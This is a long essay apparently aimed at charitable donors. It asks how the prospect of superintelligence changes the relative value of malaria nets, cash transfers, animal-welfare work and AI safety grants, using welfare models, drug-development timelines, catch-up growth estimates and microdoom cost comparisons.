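Strawberry Calm made up numbers for two possible futures. In one, an ordinary future, people live to 80 and get one unit of welfare a year. In the other, superintelligence arrives in 50 years, and people then live to 1,000 and get 1,000 units a year. Strawberry Calm thinks the numbers for life after superintelligence are too low.

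Without superintelligence, the rescue raises the child's lifetime welfare from 5 to 80, a benefit of log 80 − log 5 = 2.77. The cash raises each adult's from 80 to 160, a benefit of 0.69 each, or 6.93 for all ten. With superintelligence, the rescued child gets 50 + 950 × 1,000 = 950,050 units instead of 5, a benefit of 12.15. The cash adds 50 units to the 950,050 each adult would have had anyway, a benefit of 0.00005 each.

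| Probability of superintelligence | One life saved | Ten incomes doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 6.93 |
| 0.5 | 7.46 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 12.15 | 0.0005 |

The two gifts are equally good at a probability of about 25%.

The model greatly overstates the value of cash. It assumes that receiving one year's income doubles an adult's welfare for life, while GiveWell's estimate is closer to a doubling for one year. With a one-year doubling, lifetime welfare rises from 80 to 81, and the ten adults together gain 0.12. Without AI, the child's gain of 2.77 is 22 times as large. So AI reverses the choice only for a donor who thinks the effects of cash last very long, or who values income much more than GiveWell does. The calculations below still assume a lifelong doubling because it is a harder test of the case for saving lives.

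Fifty years is a long wait for superintelligence by the standards of late 2026. If it arrives in ten years instead, the child's benefit in that future rises from 12.15 to 12.20 and the adults' falls to 0.0001, but the break-even probability stays at 25%. The date hardly matters in this model because centuries of very good life far outweigh whatever came before them.

Extinction matters more, and the original model leaves it out. Suppose the adults who receive cash are 30 now, and superintelligence arrives in ten years and may kill everyone. If it does, the child whose life was saved dies at 15 instead of 5, and the adults die at 40 after ten better years. Counting the benefit of the cash only from age 30 also lowers its value in an ordinary future, from 6.93 to 4.86.

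| What happens | One life saved | Ten incomes doubled |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| AI goes well in ten years | 12.2 | 0.0001 |
| AI kills everyone in ten years | 1.10 | 2.23 |

Giving cash is worth more than saving the child if AI changes little, and also if AI kills everyone, so the case for saving the child depends entirely on the chance that AI goes well. That chance has to exceed about 15% if the alternative is an ordinary future, or about 9% if the alternative is extinction. When a commenter objected that AI would probably kill everyone, Strawberry Calm answered that the argument would still be persuasive with an 80% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of very long lives and a 10% chance of business as usual. With those numbers, saving the life is worth 2.4 and giving the cash 2.3. The two are nearly equal, but saving the life compares better with cash than it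 would in a world without AI.

### Adding up the years instead

This result depends heavily on the logarithmic scale. If a life's value is instead the sum of its welfare, and the other original assumptions still hold, a 50% chance of superintelligence makes the rescue worth about 475,000 units and the cash 650. The rescue is then more than 700 times as valuable as the cash, compared with about twice as valuable on the logarithmic scale. The break-even probability falls from 25% to about 0.08%.

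Neither scale is clearly right. Someone who simply adds up years should accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, as long as it comes with a small bonus. Few people would, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out. But the logarithmic scale also gives a strange result: saving a baby on its first day of life scores 10.3, nearly four times as much as saving a five-year-old, only because the baby has had almost no welfare so far. GiveWell gives much more weight to saving the five-year-old.

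Much of the 700-fold gap also comes from the assumption that each year of life will be 1,000 times better. Bostrom's estimate of what existing people stand to gain doesn't need this assumption. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Bostrom considers this conservative because AI could also reduce deaths from accidents and infections. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, start from the 0.13% yearly risk of an American aged 30 and get 770 years, leaving aside wars and other global catastrophes.

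If AI has an 80% chance of killing everyone in ten years, a 10% chance of going well and giving the rescued child 1,400 more years of ordinary quality, and a 10% chance of changing little, the child can expect about 157 more years. That is twice as many as without AI, even though the child will most likely die at 15. A commenter on Strawberry Calm's post made the same point, that AI could greatly shorten the median life while lengthening the average one. AI should therefore raise the value of the rescue for a donor who cares about the average outcome and lower it for one who cares about the most likely outcome.

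If people lived this long, the difference GiveWell sees between the value of saving a child and saving an old person would also nearly disappear. Each would lose about 1,400 years by dying now, provided the old person would otherwise have lived until AI arrived.

Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss a view that falls between the logarithm and plain addition. Many philosophers think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the chain of memories and other links between a person now and the same person later. If each year preserves 99% of that link, and later years count in proportion to how much of it remains, even an endless life is worth at most 99 years to the person at its start. By the same calculation, an ordinary life with 75 years left is worth 52. A very long life is then less than twice as good as an ordinary one, so AI changes the value of saving a life only modestly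 unless it also makes each year much better.

The child also has to get the treatment. Coey (2026) suggests that AI might move radical life extension from "too hard" to "achievable at considerable expense". A $6 net doesn't reliably reach children in the Congo today, so they might wait a long time for an expensive therapy. If there is a 10% chance of a good outcome, and the therapy would reach this child in one in five of those futures, the child has a 2% chance of the long life. That chance is too low to favour saving the life in the logarithmic model, but far more than enough if years simply add up.

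### Who should accept the objections

Strawberry Calm's argument assumes a *person-affecting view*, on which an act is good because it benefits particular people, not because it adds happy people to the world. One commenter replied that a civilisation with superintelligence could create as many happy people as it wanted, so a child's death now need not mean fewer happy lives later. Philosophers call this replaceability. Strawberry Calm answered that killing 1,000 infants would be wrong even if their parents then had 1,000 more.

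On a person-affecting view, the objection fails because the new people do nothing for the child who died. *Repugnance and replacement* describes an extreme case, in which a much larger population with lives barely worth living replaces everyone alive. Person-affecting intuitions generally count against this replacement, since it is worse for the people already there. Even if we reject the person-affecting view, the objection works only if the future will contain the same number of happy lives whether or not this child survives. If the child is an extra person, saving them increases the total number of happy lives.

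A different worry is that the resources for human welfare after superintelligence may be fixed, so that one more survivor leaves everyone else with slightly less. A person-affecting view has to count these losses, because the people who lose a little also exist already, so Strawberry Calm wasn't quite right to reply that the worry matters only if ethics is about maximising pleasure, whoever feels it. The losses cancel the child's gain if welfare simply adds up, but not on the logarithmic scale, where eight billion people each lose about one part in eight billion of their lifetime welfare, a total loss of 1, while the child gains 12.2. If the child's share would otherwise have gone to creating new happy minds, however, only someone who rejects the person-affecting view has a reason to object.

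Another objection, which applies whatever one thinks about creating people, is that if years add up without limit, a tiny chance of an enormous lifespan can dominate everything else. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion-year life, perhaps as a computer simulation of the person's brain, adds 1,000 years to life expectancy, more than ten times an ordinary lifespan. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that this looks fanatical, but reply that people who depart from expected value are open to "money pumps", series of trades in which each step looks acceptable but the whole leaves them worse off. Many donors will still prefer to ignore such chances. They can do so and keep the argument for saving the child, because a 10% chance of living 1,400 years isn't tiny. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that if a treatment that stops ageing has even an 8% chance of working, most of a 30-year-old American's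 expected remaining years lie more than a century away.

The long-run effects of saving a child may also be unknowable. The child may have descendants, burn fuel, start a business or vote for a bad government. If a future AI divides up the universe's resources based on what people alive at the time want, one more person changes the result slightly, for better or worse. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this cluelessness, though she still bases her giving on GiveWell's recommendations.

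*Person-affecting views may be dominated* (Shulman, 2019) mainly argues that life extension makes the far future matter even on a person-affecting view, because people alive now might still be there. It also explains that almost anything people do soon changes which children are born, and that some versions of the view don't count people whose existence depends on the choice. Leaving those people out seems to remove most of the uncertainty about a rescue's long-run effects, but a donor who credits the child with centuries of life still can't ignore what happens in those centuries. The rescue's value therefore becomes harder to know as the donor credits the child with a longer life.

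### The same years are at stake for everyone

If one rescued child might live 1,400 years, so might the other eight billion people alive today, and extinction would take that chance from all of them. Lewis (2018) argued in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that extinction would be a vast harm even if future generations didn't count, because all 7.6 billion people then alive would die prematurely. He concluded that even fairly small reductions in the risk could be highly cost-effective. Longer lives would strengthen this argument, because each person would lose more years.

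They may even help AI safety work more than they help bed nets. The donor's $10,000 could buy nets that prevent 2.4 deaths, or fund an AI safety grant that prevents 0.8 if it reduces the risk by one in ten billion, which is an invented figure. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of going well in ten years, a 10% chance of killing everyone at that point, and an 80% chance of changing little. Suppose also that successful safety work turns the catastrophe into the good outcome, and that the average person is 30 and has 40 years left.

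| How to count | Nets | AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained, if lifespans stay ordinary | 164 | 24 |
| Years gained, if good AI adds 1,400 years | 485 | 1,120 |
| Logarithms, if lifespans stay ordinary | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Logarithms, if good AI adds 1,400 years | 6.9 | 2.9 |

If each added year of life counts equally, the prospect of long lives triples the value of the nets but multiplies the value of the safety grant by 47, and the grant overtakes the nets. The grant gains more because a child saved from malaria has only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the good future, while everyone the safety work saves from the catastrophe reaches it. On the logarithmic scale the nets stay ahead, but their lead shrinks from 14 times the grant's value to about 2.4 times. If the safety work succeeds by stopping companies from building dangerous AI at all, the people it saves have lives of ordinary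 length, so the grant is worth no more than it would be without life extension.

So a donor who uses long lifespans to argue for nets must also count them when valuing AI safety. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude both that preventing early deaths becomes more pressing and that reducing the risk of extinction remains a priority. They add that their argument would favour research on life extension and more willingness to take risks with AI, since slow progress could come too late for people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, so on a person-affecting view, the deaths during a delay count against safety work that postpones a good outcome.

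Donors who reject the person-affecting view have a further reason to prefer AI safety, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. *It's Good To Create Happy People* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) suggests that the future could contain around 10⁵² people. If even a small fraction of that number is realistic and each life counts, the few hundred years of life that nets add are negligible compared with any real reduction in extinction risk.

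## Whether AI would end malaria, poverty and factory farming, and how soon

Some people who expect transformative AI soon see little point in working on malaria, poverty or farm animals today. They think an aligned AI, meaning one that does what people intend, will solve these problems faster and better than charities can. Even if it does, the good that charities do before then still counts in full. The argument reduces only the value of later benefits, and by how much depends on when AI would end each problem.

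The prospect of superhuman AI doesn't by itself make malaria charity pointless. If it did, AI safety work would be pointless too, since a superhuman AI researcher would also be better at safety research. People in AI safety can answer that someone has to make the first such researchers trustworthy before anyone relies on them. Malaria charities can similarly answer that children need nets until something better reaches them.

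### From a molecule to a village

If an AI designed a drug that protected a child from malaria for a year with a single dose, families in the Congo would still need nets until the drug had passed every later step, from trials to delivery. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for projects that prepare global health for transformative AI, suggests that AI will greatly speed up the search for drug targets and the design of molecules, but will have much less effect on laboratory experiments, clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing.

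| Step | How AI might speed it up | What could still hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Finding targets, designing molecules | Laboratory experiments |
| Trials | Choosing better drugs, so that fewer trials fail | Waiting to see whether people stay well |
| Approval | Preparing and checking applications | Too few regulators, slow procedures |
| Manufacture | Designing cheaper processes | Building and equipping factories |
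| Payment | Lower prices, richer donors | Donors and governments that choose not to pay |
| Delivery | Forecasting demand, planning routes | Bad roads, fighting, theft, distrust |

People disagree most about how much AI would speed up clinical trials. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. According to figures from the American drug regulator, quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the first phase of trials takes several months, the second takes several months to two years, and the third takes one to four years. That adds up to roughly two to seven years, not counting the gaps between phases.

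Drugs that AI has helped design give some evidence about the failure rate. ProMarket, an economics publication, cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen such molecules. In the first phase, which mainly checks safety, 80% to 90% succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In the second phase, the first real test of whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, which is normal for the industry. At those rates, about a third of AI-designed molecules would reach the third phase, compared with a fifth of ordinary ones. That gain is useful, but it doesn't shorten any single trial.

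By mid-November 2026 the US drug regulator had not approved any AI-discovered drug, though it was due to decide on one in early 2027. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports sceptics' worry that the failure rate for new drugs will stay at about 90% unless developers get better at predicting how responses vary between people. The lack of approvals is poor evidence of what the models of late 2026 can design, because drugs now in late trials began with much weaker AI. It is better evidence of how long testing takes.

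Malaria is a relatively easy case. Many children in the worst areas catch it every season, so a trial of a preventive drug can quickly show whether it works. Covid vaccines went from design to first authorisation in under a year, which shows that regulators and companies can move fast when governments want them to.

Suppose AI designs the malaria drug at the start of 2028. With trials of ordinary length, testing would end between 2030 and 2035. With Amodei's one-year trials, it would end in early 2029, and the drug might reach villages in 2030 or 2031 if every later step also went quickly. A net hung in late 2028 wears out in late 2031, so even in the fast case it would protect a family for a good part of its life before the drug arrived.

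### Four questions about a problem

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, has proposed a rough test of whether AI could solve a problem largely by itself. Under this test, the answer depends on how many separate things have to go right, whether AI is good at each of them, whether opponents will use AI too, and when today's work would produce results.

Each added condition lowers the chance of success because the probabilities multiply. If ending a disease takes only a new drug and enough money, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of getting both is 64%. If it also takes a cooperative government and public trust, again at 80% each, the chance falls to 41%. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats the conditions as independent, when they are partly linked. For example, an AI boom that makes drugs cheap to invent also makes them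 easier to pay for.

Rethink Priorities is most confident that AI will help with invention. It also expects AI to lower costs, but is much less sure that AI will improve politics or culture. By this standard, AI seems well suited to ending malaria, since the remaining obstacles are mostly technical and financial. No industry profits from malaria, so nobody will use AI to oppose efforts to end it. The fourth question favours the nets, which do most of their good within a few years.

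The test covers what AI could do largely alone, but a donor needs to know whether anyone will solve the problem, with or without AI. Even without curing anything, AI could make the donor's gift of nets unnecessary by making someone else rich enough to buy them. One new AI billionaire might be able to close the Against Malaria Foundation's whole funding gap.

A disease can keep killing people after science has found a treatment, as HIV does. Modern drugs keep people with HIV alive for decades, but someone has to supply them every year. In January 2025 the American government suspended most of its foreign aid, and in March it said it would cancel 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its aid agency. Rethink Priorities used HIV treatment as its example of a political failure undoing a medical success, and put the resulting deaths at 14 million between 2025 and 2030.

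That figure covers deaths from every cause, not only HIV. It comes from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how all of USAID's spending, including food aid, schooling and sanitation, affected mortality. In data from 133 countries between 2001 and 2021, high USAID funding per person was associated with 15% lower mortality, after adjusting for income, health services and other differences. The paper projects 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million, if the 83% cut went ahead in 2025 and all funding stopped from 2026. For HIV alone, it cites a separate estimate of 0.77 to 2.93 million deaths, which also includes the effect of cuts by other donors.

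Even the total is uncertain. Cavalcanti and colleagues acknowledge that countries with more aid may differ from others in ways their study couldn't measure. Asterisk, a magazine that commissioned its own forecasts of deaths from the cuts, notes that the government reinstated some funding after an outcry. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* cites another estimate, of 9.4 million deaths by 2030 if development aid falls by 11% a year.

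The example still holds after the correction. Even 770,000 deaths would be a terrible toll from a disease that doctors can already control, and an AI-designed malaria drug would depend on many of the same budgets.

### Poor countries in an AI boom

Extreme poverty is harder to end with a single invention. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by the grantmaker Rafael Latham-Proença, uses the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's. Industrialization eventually reached both countries, but the ratio is now about 25.

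Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models the economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. A firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. If *K* is the amount of machinery, *L* the amount of labour and *f* the share of tasks that machines do, output is

*Y* = (*K* ÷ *f*)ᶠ × (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))¹⁻ᶠ

All the tasks are necessary, so doing more of one can't fully make up for neglecting another. When machines do 40% of tasks, doubling the machinery raises output by only 32%, because people become the bottleneck. At 90%, the same doubling raises output by 87%, and at 100% it doubles output.

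Under full automation, machines can also build more machines without human labor, and the economy grows as fast as it can reinvest. Latham-Proença takes the growth rate from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their example, each year a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output, owners reinvest 56% of that output, and 10% of the capital wears out. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18% a year.

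In the central scenario, rich countries and China take 15 years to reach full automation, and their annual growth rises from 2% to 18%. Latham-Proença allows a few years for research and software, then about another decade for factories, power stations and regulation. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

One reason for the lag is that automation saves more money where wages are high. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves $15,000 if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but loses $48,000 if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe. Firms in poor countries also pay higher interest on machines and often lack the reliable electricity and trained managers to run them. If these disadvantages make a machine ten times less competitive with labour than in rich countries, and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is 3 × log₂10, or about ten years.

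The historical figure is similar. The internet and personal computers reached slow-adopting countries about six years later than fast-adopting ones, and mobile phones about eight years later. Poor countries also used new technologies less intensively once they had them, so Latham-Proença adds a few years.

The model's equations give these average yearly incomes for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, starting from $4,200.

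| Years since the boom began | If AI adoption had no lag | With a ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7,600 | $5,400 |
| 15 | $17,000 | $6,400 |
| 20 | $43,000 | $9,700 |
| 25 | $108,000 | $22,000 |

After 25 years, poor countries' incomes are a fifth of what they would have been without the lag, which is the shortfall Latham-Proença stresses. They are still about five times as high as today, which would end most extreme poverty if the gains were reasonably well spread. But AI adds nothing to these incomes for the first ten years, so someone who accepts the central scenario should not expect growth to make cash transfers obsolete for at least a decade after the boom begins, even if AI transforms California much sooner.

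Latham-Proença concludes instead that speeding up adoption would be enormously valuable. By Coefficient Giving's conversion of income into welfare, cutting the lag by one year would be worth as much as saving 115 million lives. The benefit is higher income rather than deaths prevented, and is equivalent to doubling the income of each of the 5.4 billion people for about two years. With GiveWell's weights, which value a young child's life more highly relative to income, it would equal roughly 85 million lives.

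Coefficient Giving's conversion implies that the donor's $10,000 of nets does as much good as bringing AI adoption forward across the developing world by two-thirds of a second, or by about seven seconds if the boom has only a one-in-ten chance of happening. Work on adoption could be extremely cost-effective, but the model doesn't include the cost of speeding adoption up by a second. Latham-Proença thinks economic policy can shorten the lag but doesn't claim to know exactly which policies would.

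How much the gap matters depends partly on what happens after the 25 years. Growth might stay high everywhere and leave the gap at five to one, or the boom might fade and let poor countries catch up as its last effects reach them. Growth in the leading economies might also keep accelerating, so that the gap widens rapidly and whoever is ahead perhaps sets the rules permanently. In the best future, poor countries grow faster than rich ones and close the gap. Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free, and doubts that it will, because so much of AI's benefit will come from expensive machines.

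### How far to trust the lag

The result depends heavily on full automation. If machines take over only half of people's current tasks, growth peaks at 7.7% and the welfare loss from the lag falls by more than 60%. If AI automates office work but robots remain clumsy, poor countries may gain ground. In standard trade theory, cheap office work by AI pushes down the wages of educated people, who mostly live in rich countries, and raises the relative value of manual work. Latham-Proença concedes that the argument matters much less without capable robots. Even if wages then converged, incomes might still diverge, because people in rich countries own most of the AI and would collect most of its profits.

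The ten-year lag is also less certain than it looks. The estimate comes from technologies such as mobile phones, which never offered anything close to 18% growth, and governments and firms might move faster for larger gains. A long lag is also less likely if the boom is very quick, because falling machine costs speed up the boom and shorten the lag. If costs fell fast enough to shorten the boom from 15 years to six, the lag would shrink from ten years to about four.

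On the other hand, some countries might never complete the transition. Much of the world still hasn't fully adopted electricity, and automation abroad could destroy the kind of low-wage factory jobs through which countries such as South Korea grew rich. Latham-Proença calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet", which seems right because the reasons for expecting some lag are much stronger than the evidence for ten years.

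The model also leaves out gifts, which are the quickest way for AI to end poverty. Money from someone in a rich country can help a poor family even if its village has no robots. Giving $1,000 a year to each of a billion people would cost $1 trillion, less than 1% of the world's current output of about $110 trillion. In the central scenario, the leading economies nearly quadruple in 15 years. If the United States then gave the same 0.24% of its income as in 2023, its aid would rise from $55 billion to about $200 billion. Mobile payments could deliver much of this money within months.

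The world could already afford large transfers to poor people, and it hasn't made them. The United States cut its aid in 2025 while it was richer than ever. AI does raise the chance of such transfers, because greater wealth makes giving easier and a few very rich people could act without waiting for voters. But an aligned AI wouldn't automatically lead to them, since it would presumably leave its owners free to keep their money.

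Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed view, which depends on what keeps poor countries poor. If the main cause is geography, including tropical disease, heat and poor soils, AI looks very promising. It can help develop drugs for neglected tropical diseases, which account for about 12% of the world's disease burden but get less than 1% of research spending. It can also improve weather forecasts and crop breeding.

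If the main cause of poverty is bad government, AI could help or harm. A competent state could use it to collect taxes and detect fraud. A dictator could use it to watch citizens and would depend less on their labour. Demand for minerals such as cobalt could enrich corrupt elites in the Congo, where the donor's nets are going. If countries escape poverty mainly by exporting cheap manufactured goods, automation in rich countries may prevent others from doing the same. AI may also take over the call-centre and data-entry work that could have replaced those exports.

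Rethink Priorities concludes that the obstacles AI can most clearly remove may not be the ones that hold poor countries back. The study gives no probabilities and doesn't consider superintelligence, so it can't rule out a much faster change. But its argument supports treating malaria and poverty separately, because AI could plausibly end malaria in a country that stays poor. Mobile money has had a similar but smaller effect in East Africa, where it has reduced poverty without clearly making the overall economy more productive.

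### Factory farming has defenders

AI could end factory farming quickly through cultivated meat. It might design an efficient way to grow the meat, skipping years of gradual improvement. Investors made rich by AI could then pay for many factories at once, perhaps enough to meet demand within a couple of years. If cultivated meat were far cheaper than ordinary meat, eating habits might change faster than they ever have. People might also become wealthy enough to easily afford higher welfare standards for farm animals.

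Low prices for meat substitutes may not be enough to end factory farming, however. When a student dining hall served plant-based ground beef prepared and priced the same as real beef, students ate only slightly less beef. Richer people also care less about food prices, so if an AI boom made people richer, cheap substitutes could lose some of their advantage. Seven American states have already banned cultivated meat, although companies have hardly begun to sell it.

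Factory farming does badly on the third of Rethink Priorities' questions, because meat companies will have AI too. They can use it to run farms more cheaply, to lobby and to advertise. An AI that faithfully serves its users will protect animals only if its users want it to, and most people today buy meat from factory farms. If AI ended poverty without changing attitudes to animals, factory farming would probably expand, since people in poor countries eat more meat as their incomes rise. Even without an AI boom, the number of farmed animals, including invertebrates, could as much as double between 2023 and 2033.

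A donor should therefore consider AI much less likely to end factory farming soon than to end malaria. But some work for animals could lose its value even while factory farming continues. A cage-free promise can lapse, so a donor should assume a higher annual chance that it stops helping animals than that factory farming ends. Paying scientists to develop cultivated meat may also become less useful, because AI may soon do that research better. Work on laws and public attitudes addresses the obstacles that AI seems least likely to remove.

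### What funders are preparing for

Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10 million to $30 million through its call for proposals, which closed to applications on August 21, 2026. It wanted ideas for several possible futures. In one, AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and the main problem becomes getting treatments approved and distributed. In another, explosive growth makes it technically possible to end poverty quickly, but nobody has arranged to share the gains. In a third, automation closes off factory and office exports, so poor countries lose jobs and tax revenue.

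Possible grants based on these scenarios include preparing clinical trial sites and regulators in poor countries for a surge in new drugs, redesigning tax systems that depend on wages, and planning an international body to bring AI's benefits to the poor. Coefficient Giving also wanted research on whether funders should value health more highly relative to income, or spend less on problems where AI is likely to speed up progress anyway. It excluded projects that only use AI as a tool in health or education, which it funds elsewhere.

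The budget equals 1% to 3% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving committed to GiveWell's grants for 2026. So a large funder that takes transformative AI seriously is still paying for nets and medicine, while spending a little to find out what should change. This spending is weak evidence about when AI will end malaria, since big institutions change slowly and the funder asked for ideas because it didn't have the answers. But it suggests that well-informed funders expect delivery and politics to remain obstacles after AI has solved much of the science.

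### A separate rate for each problem

A donor who uses one annual chance of obsolescence for every problem should instead estimate a separate one for each. Each estimate should add the chance that AI kills everyone to the chance that AI ends that problem, allowing for the slowest step between the invention and the people or animals it should help.

The table gives illustrative guesses for two donors who both expect very capable AI within a few years. The first thinks its effects will spread slowly and the second thinks they will spread fast. Both put the chance of extinction by the end of 2036 at 10%. The order of the three problems is better supported than any of the percentages.

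| Problem | Slow spread: ended by 2036, or everyone dead | Per year | Fast spread: ended by 2036, or everyone dead | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 55% | 8% | 90% | 21% |
| Extreme poverty | 35% | 4% | 70% | 11% |
| Factory farming | 20% | 2% | 50% | 7% |

Malaria has the highest discount rate, but nets lose a smaller share of their value than income gains do because the nets' benefits come early. If the donor's nets go up in late 2028, they prevent about 1.9 deaths in expectation at the slow-spread rate and 1.2 at the fast-spread rate, compared with 2.4 with no discount. The discount rates for poverty are lower, but an adult's forty-year income gain keeps only 49% of its value in the slow case and 22% in the fast one.

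Assuming a constant rate also understates how many deaths the nets prevent. Suppose the slow-spread donor thinks that only extinction, at 1% a year, could make nets useless before the end of 2029, and keeps the 55% total for 2036. The nets then prevent about 2.3 deaths, almost as many as if AI didn't exist. If the fast-spread donor makes the same assumption for two years instead of three, the figure rises from 1.2 to about 1.8.

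## What the same money could do in AI safety

Even a donor who expects AI's effects to spread fast can count on $10,000 of nets to prevent one or two deaths. But the same money could do more good in AI safety, so the donor has to consider the opportunity cost, the good the money would have done in its best other use.

When Rethink Priorities argued that short timelines don't make other causes useless, critics accepted much of the argument but thought it missed the point. One wrote that people favour AI safety mainly because AI is so important, which is still a reason even if AI doesn't undercut other causes. Another worried that people would ask whether their current work was still useful instead of whether they could do something with far more impact.

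Rethink Priorities replied that it had deliberately left out this comparison because weighing whole causes against each other was too big a job for one article. It agreed that undercutting wouldn't matter if AI work always outweighed everything else, but doubted that it always does. AI can also make other work more valuable. For example, restricting the ingredients for biological weapons achieves little while would-be attackers don't know how to make the weapons, but much more once AI supplies that knowledge.

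That is a fair defence of looking at projects one by one, but it doesn't help the malaria donor much. The critics were right that someone has to compare the nets with AI safety directly.

### The break-even price

A *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, one microdoom prevents 8,000 deaths in expectation. If nets save a life for $5,000, preventing that many deaths with nets costs $40 million. AI safety work therefore prevents more deaths per dollar, even counting only people alive today, if $40 million buys more than one microdoom. To do better than nets, the donor's $10,000 would have to reduce the risk by more than 2.5 in ten billion.

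GiveWell estimates that its Congo grant saves a life for about $4,100. At that figure, the break-even price falls to $33 million and the donor's threshold rises to about 3 in 10 billion. Less favourable assumptions about the nets raise the break-even price again.

| Assumption about the nets | Deaths prevented by $10,000 | Break-even price of a microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per life | 2.0 | $40 million |
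| GiveWell's Congo estimate | 2.4 | $33 million |
| The same, if AI's effects spread fast | 1.2 | $67 million |
| A grant that only just meets GiveWell's funding bar | 0.9 | $87 million |

The last row matters because the Congo grant's figure is an average. GiveWell rates the grant at 16 times its benchmark but will fund work at 6 times, so an extra donation may pay for something that saves lives at nearly $11,000 each. Some of the provinces GiveWell included in the grant were closer to the 6-times bar.

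Counting years of life rather than lives lowers the break-even price, because nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If each child would live another 68 years and the average person alive has 40 left, the price falls from $33 million to $19 million.

These prices are all within a factor of five of each other, but estimates of what a microdoom actually costs differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

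### What a microdoom costs

Nobody can rerun history many times with and without AI safety work to measure its effect, so NunoSempere (2026) starts with a guess about the whole field in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote some years before publishing it. He supposes that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, then divides that by the community's cost, assuming 300 to 10,000 people at $70,000 to $150,000 a year for an average of three to seven years. He finds this easier than estimating the effect of one researcher, which is too small to picture.

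The result is $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom, with a median of about $270,000. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the field was smaller and had reduced the risk by more than NunoSempere assumed, but also cost more per person.

The average of such a wide range depends on how it is calculated. The average cost of a microdoom is more than $900 million, because in some of NunoSempere's simulated cases the field achieves almost nothing and each microdoom becomes extremely expensive. But a million dollars buys an average of 13.6 microdooms, or about $74,000 each. A donor with a fixed sum should use the second average, because it measures what the money can be expected to do.

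In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student, estimated the value of one AI safety career using deliberately sceptical inputs. These were a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, a 5% proportional cut in that risk each time total safety research doubles, and 3.6 working years between graduation and the arrival of very capable AI. Hazem counted only 30% of the career's effect, because someone equally good might otherwise have taken the job. The career was still estimated to be worth as much as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities.

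Most of that comes from counting 90 billion people, nearly all of them not yet born. Hazem's total implies that one career reduces the risk by about 4 in 100 million, and multiplying the listed inputs gives about half that. If the researcher costs $100,000 a year, a microdoom costs $10 million to $20 million, which is only two or three times as cost-effective as the nets when counting only people alive today.

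Hazem later added a correction after a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose view the 0.75% was meant to represent, pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. That estimate lowers the price to between $300,000 and $600,000. Hazem now endorses the original calculation only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

*Introducing Impact List* describes a 2026 website that ranks philanthropists by lives saved. Its creator relies heavily on language models to combine existing analyses, and users can change the assumptions. In the comments, a researcher at ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, gave the site's cost for AI safety as $1.2 million per microdoom and compared it with a median of $2.5 million in ALLFED's own papers, for the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety.

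Older calculations disagree far more. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* supposes that $100 million a year for 30 years would lower a 10% risk from AI to 9.9%, which gives $375 per life saved. Lewis supposed that $1 billion a year for a century would lower a 1% risk from all causes over that century to 0.99%. His model gave $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with an average of $9,200, compared with about $60 for nets. The assumed risks differ by a factor of ten and the assumed total costs by a factor of about 33, and none of these figures came from a measurement.

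A comment on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites another older model, which estimated that saving the life of someone alive today costs $16 to $12,000. Lewis's figures in the table assume 40 remaining years of life per person.

| Source | Cost per microdoom | Present lives saved by $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere | $18,000 to $12.5 million | 6 to 4,400 |
| *Introducing Impact List* | $1.2 million | 67 |
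| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | $3 million | 27 |
| Hazem, sceptical inputs | $10 million to $20 million | 4 to 8 |
| Older model cited under *Microdooms averted* | $130,000 to $96 million | 0.8 to 600 |
| Lewis | $480 million to $8 billion | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Nets, for comparison | $33 million (break-even) | 2.4 |

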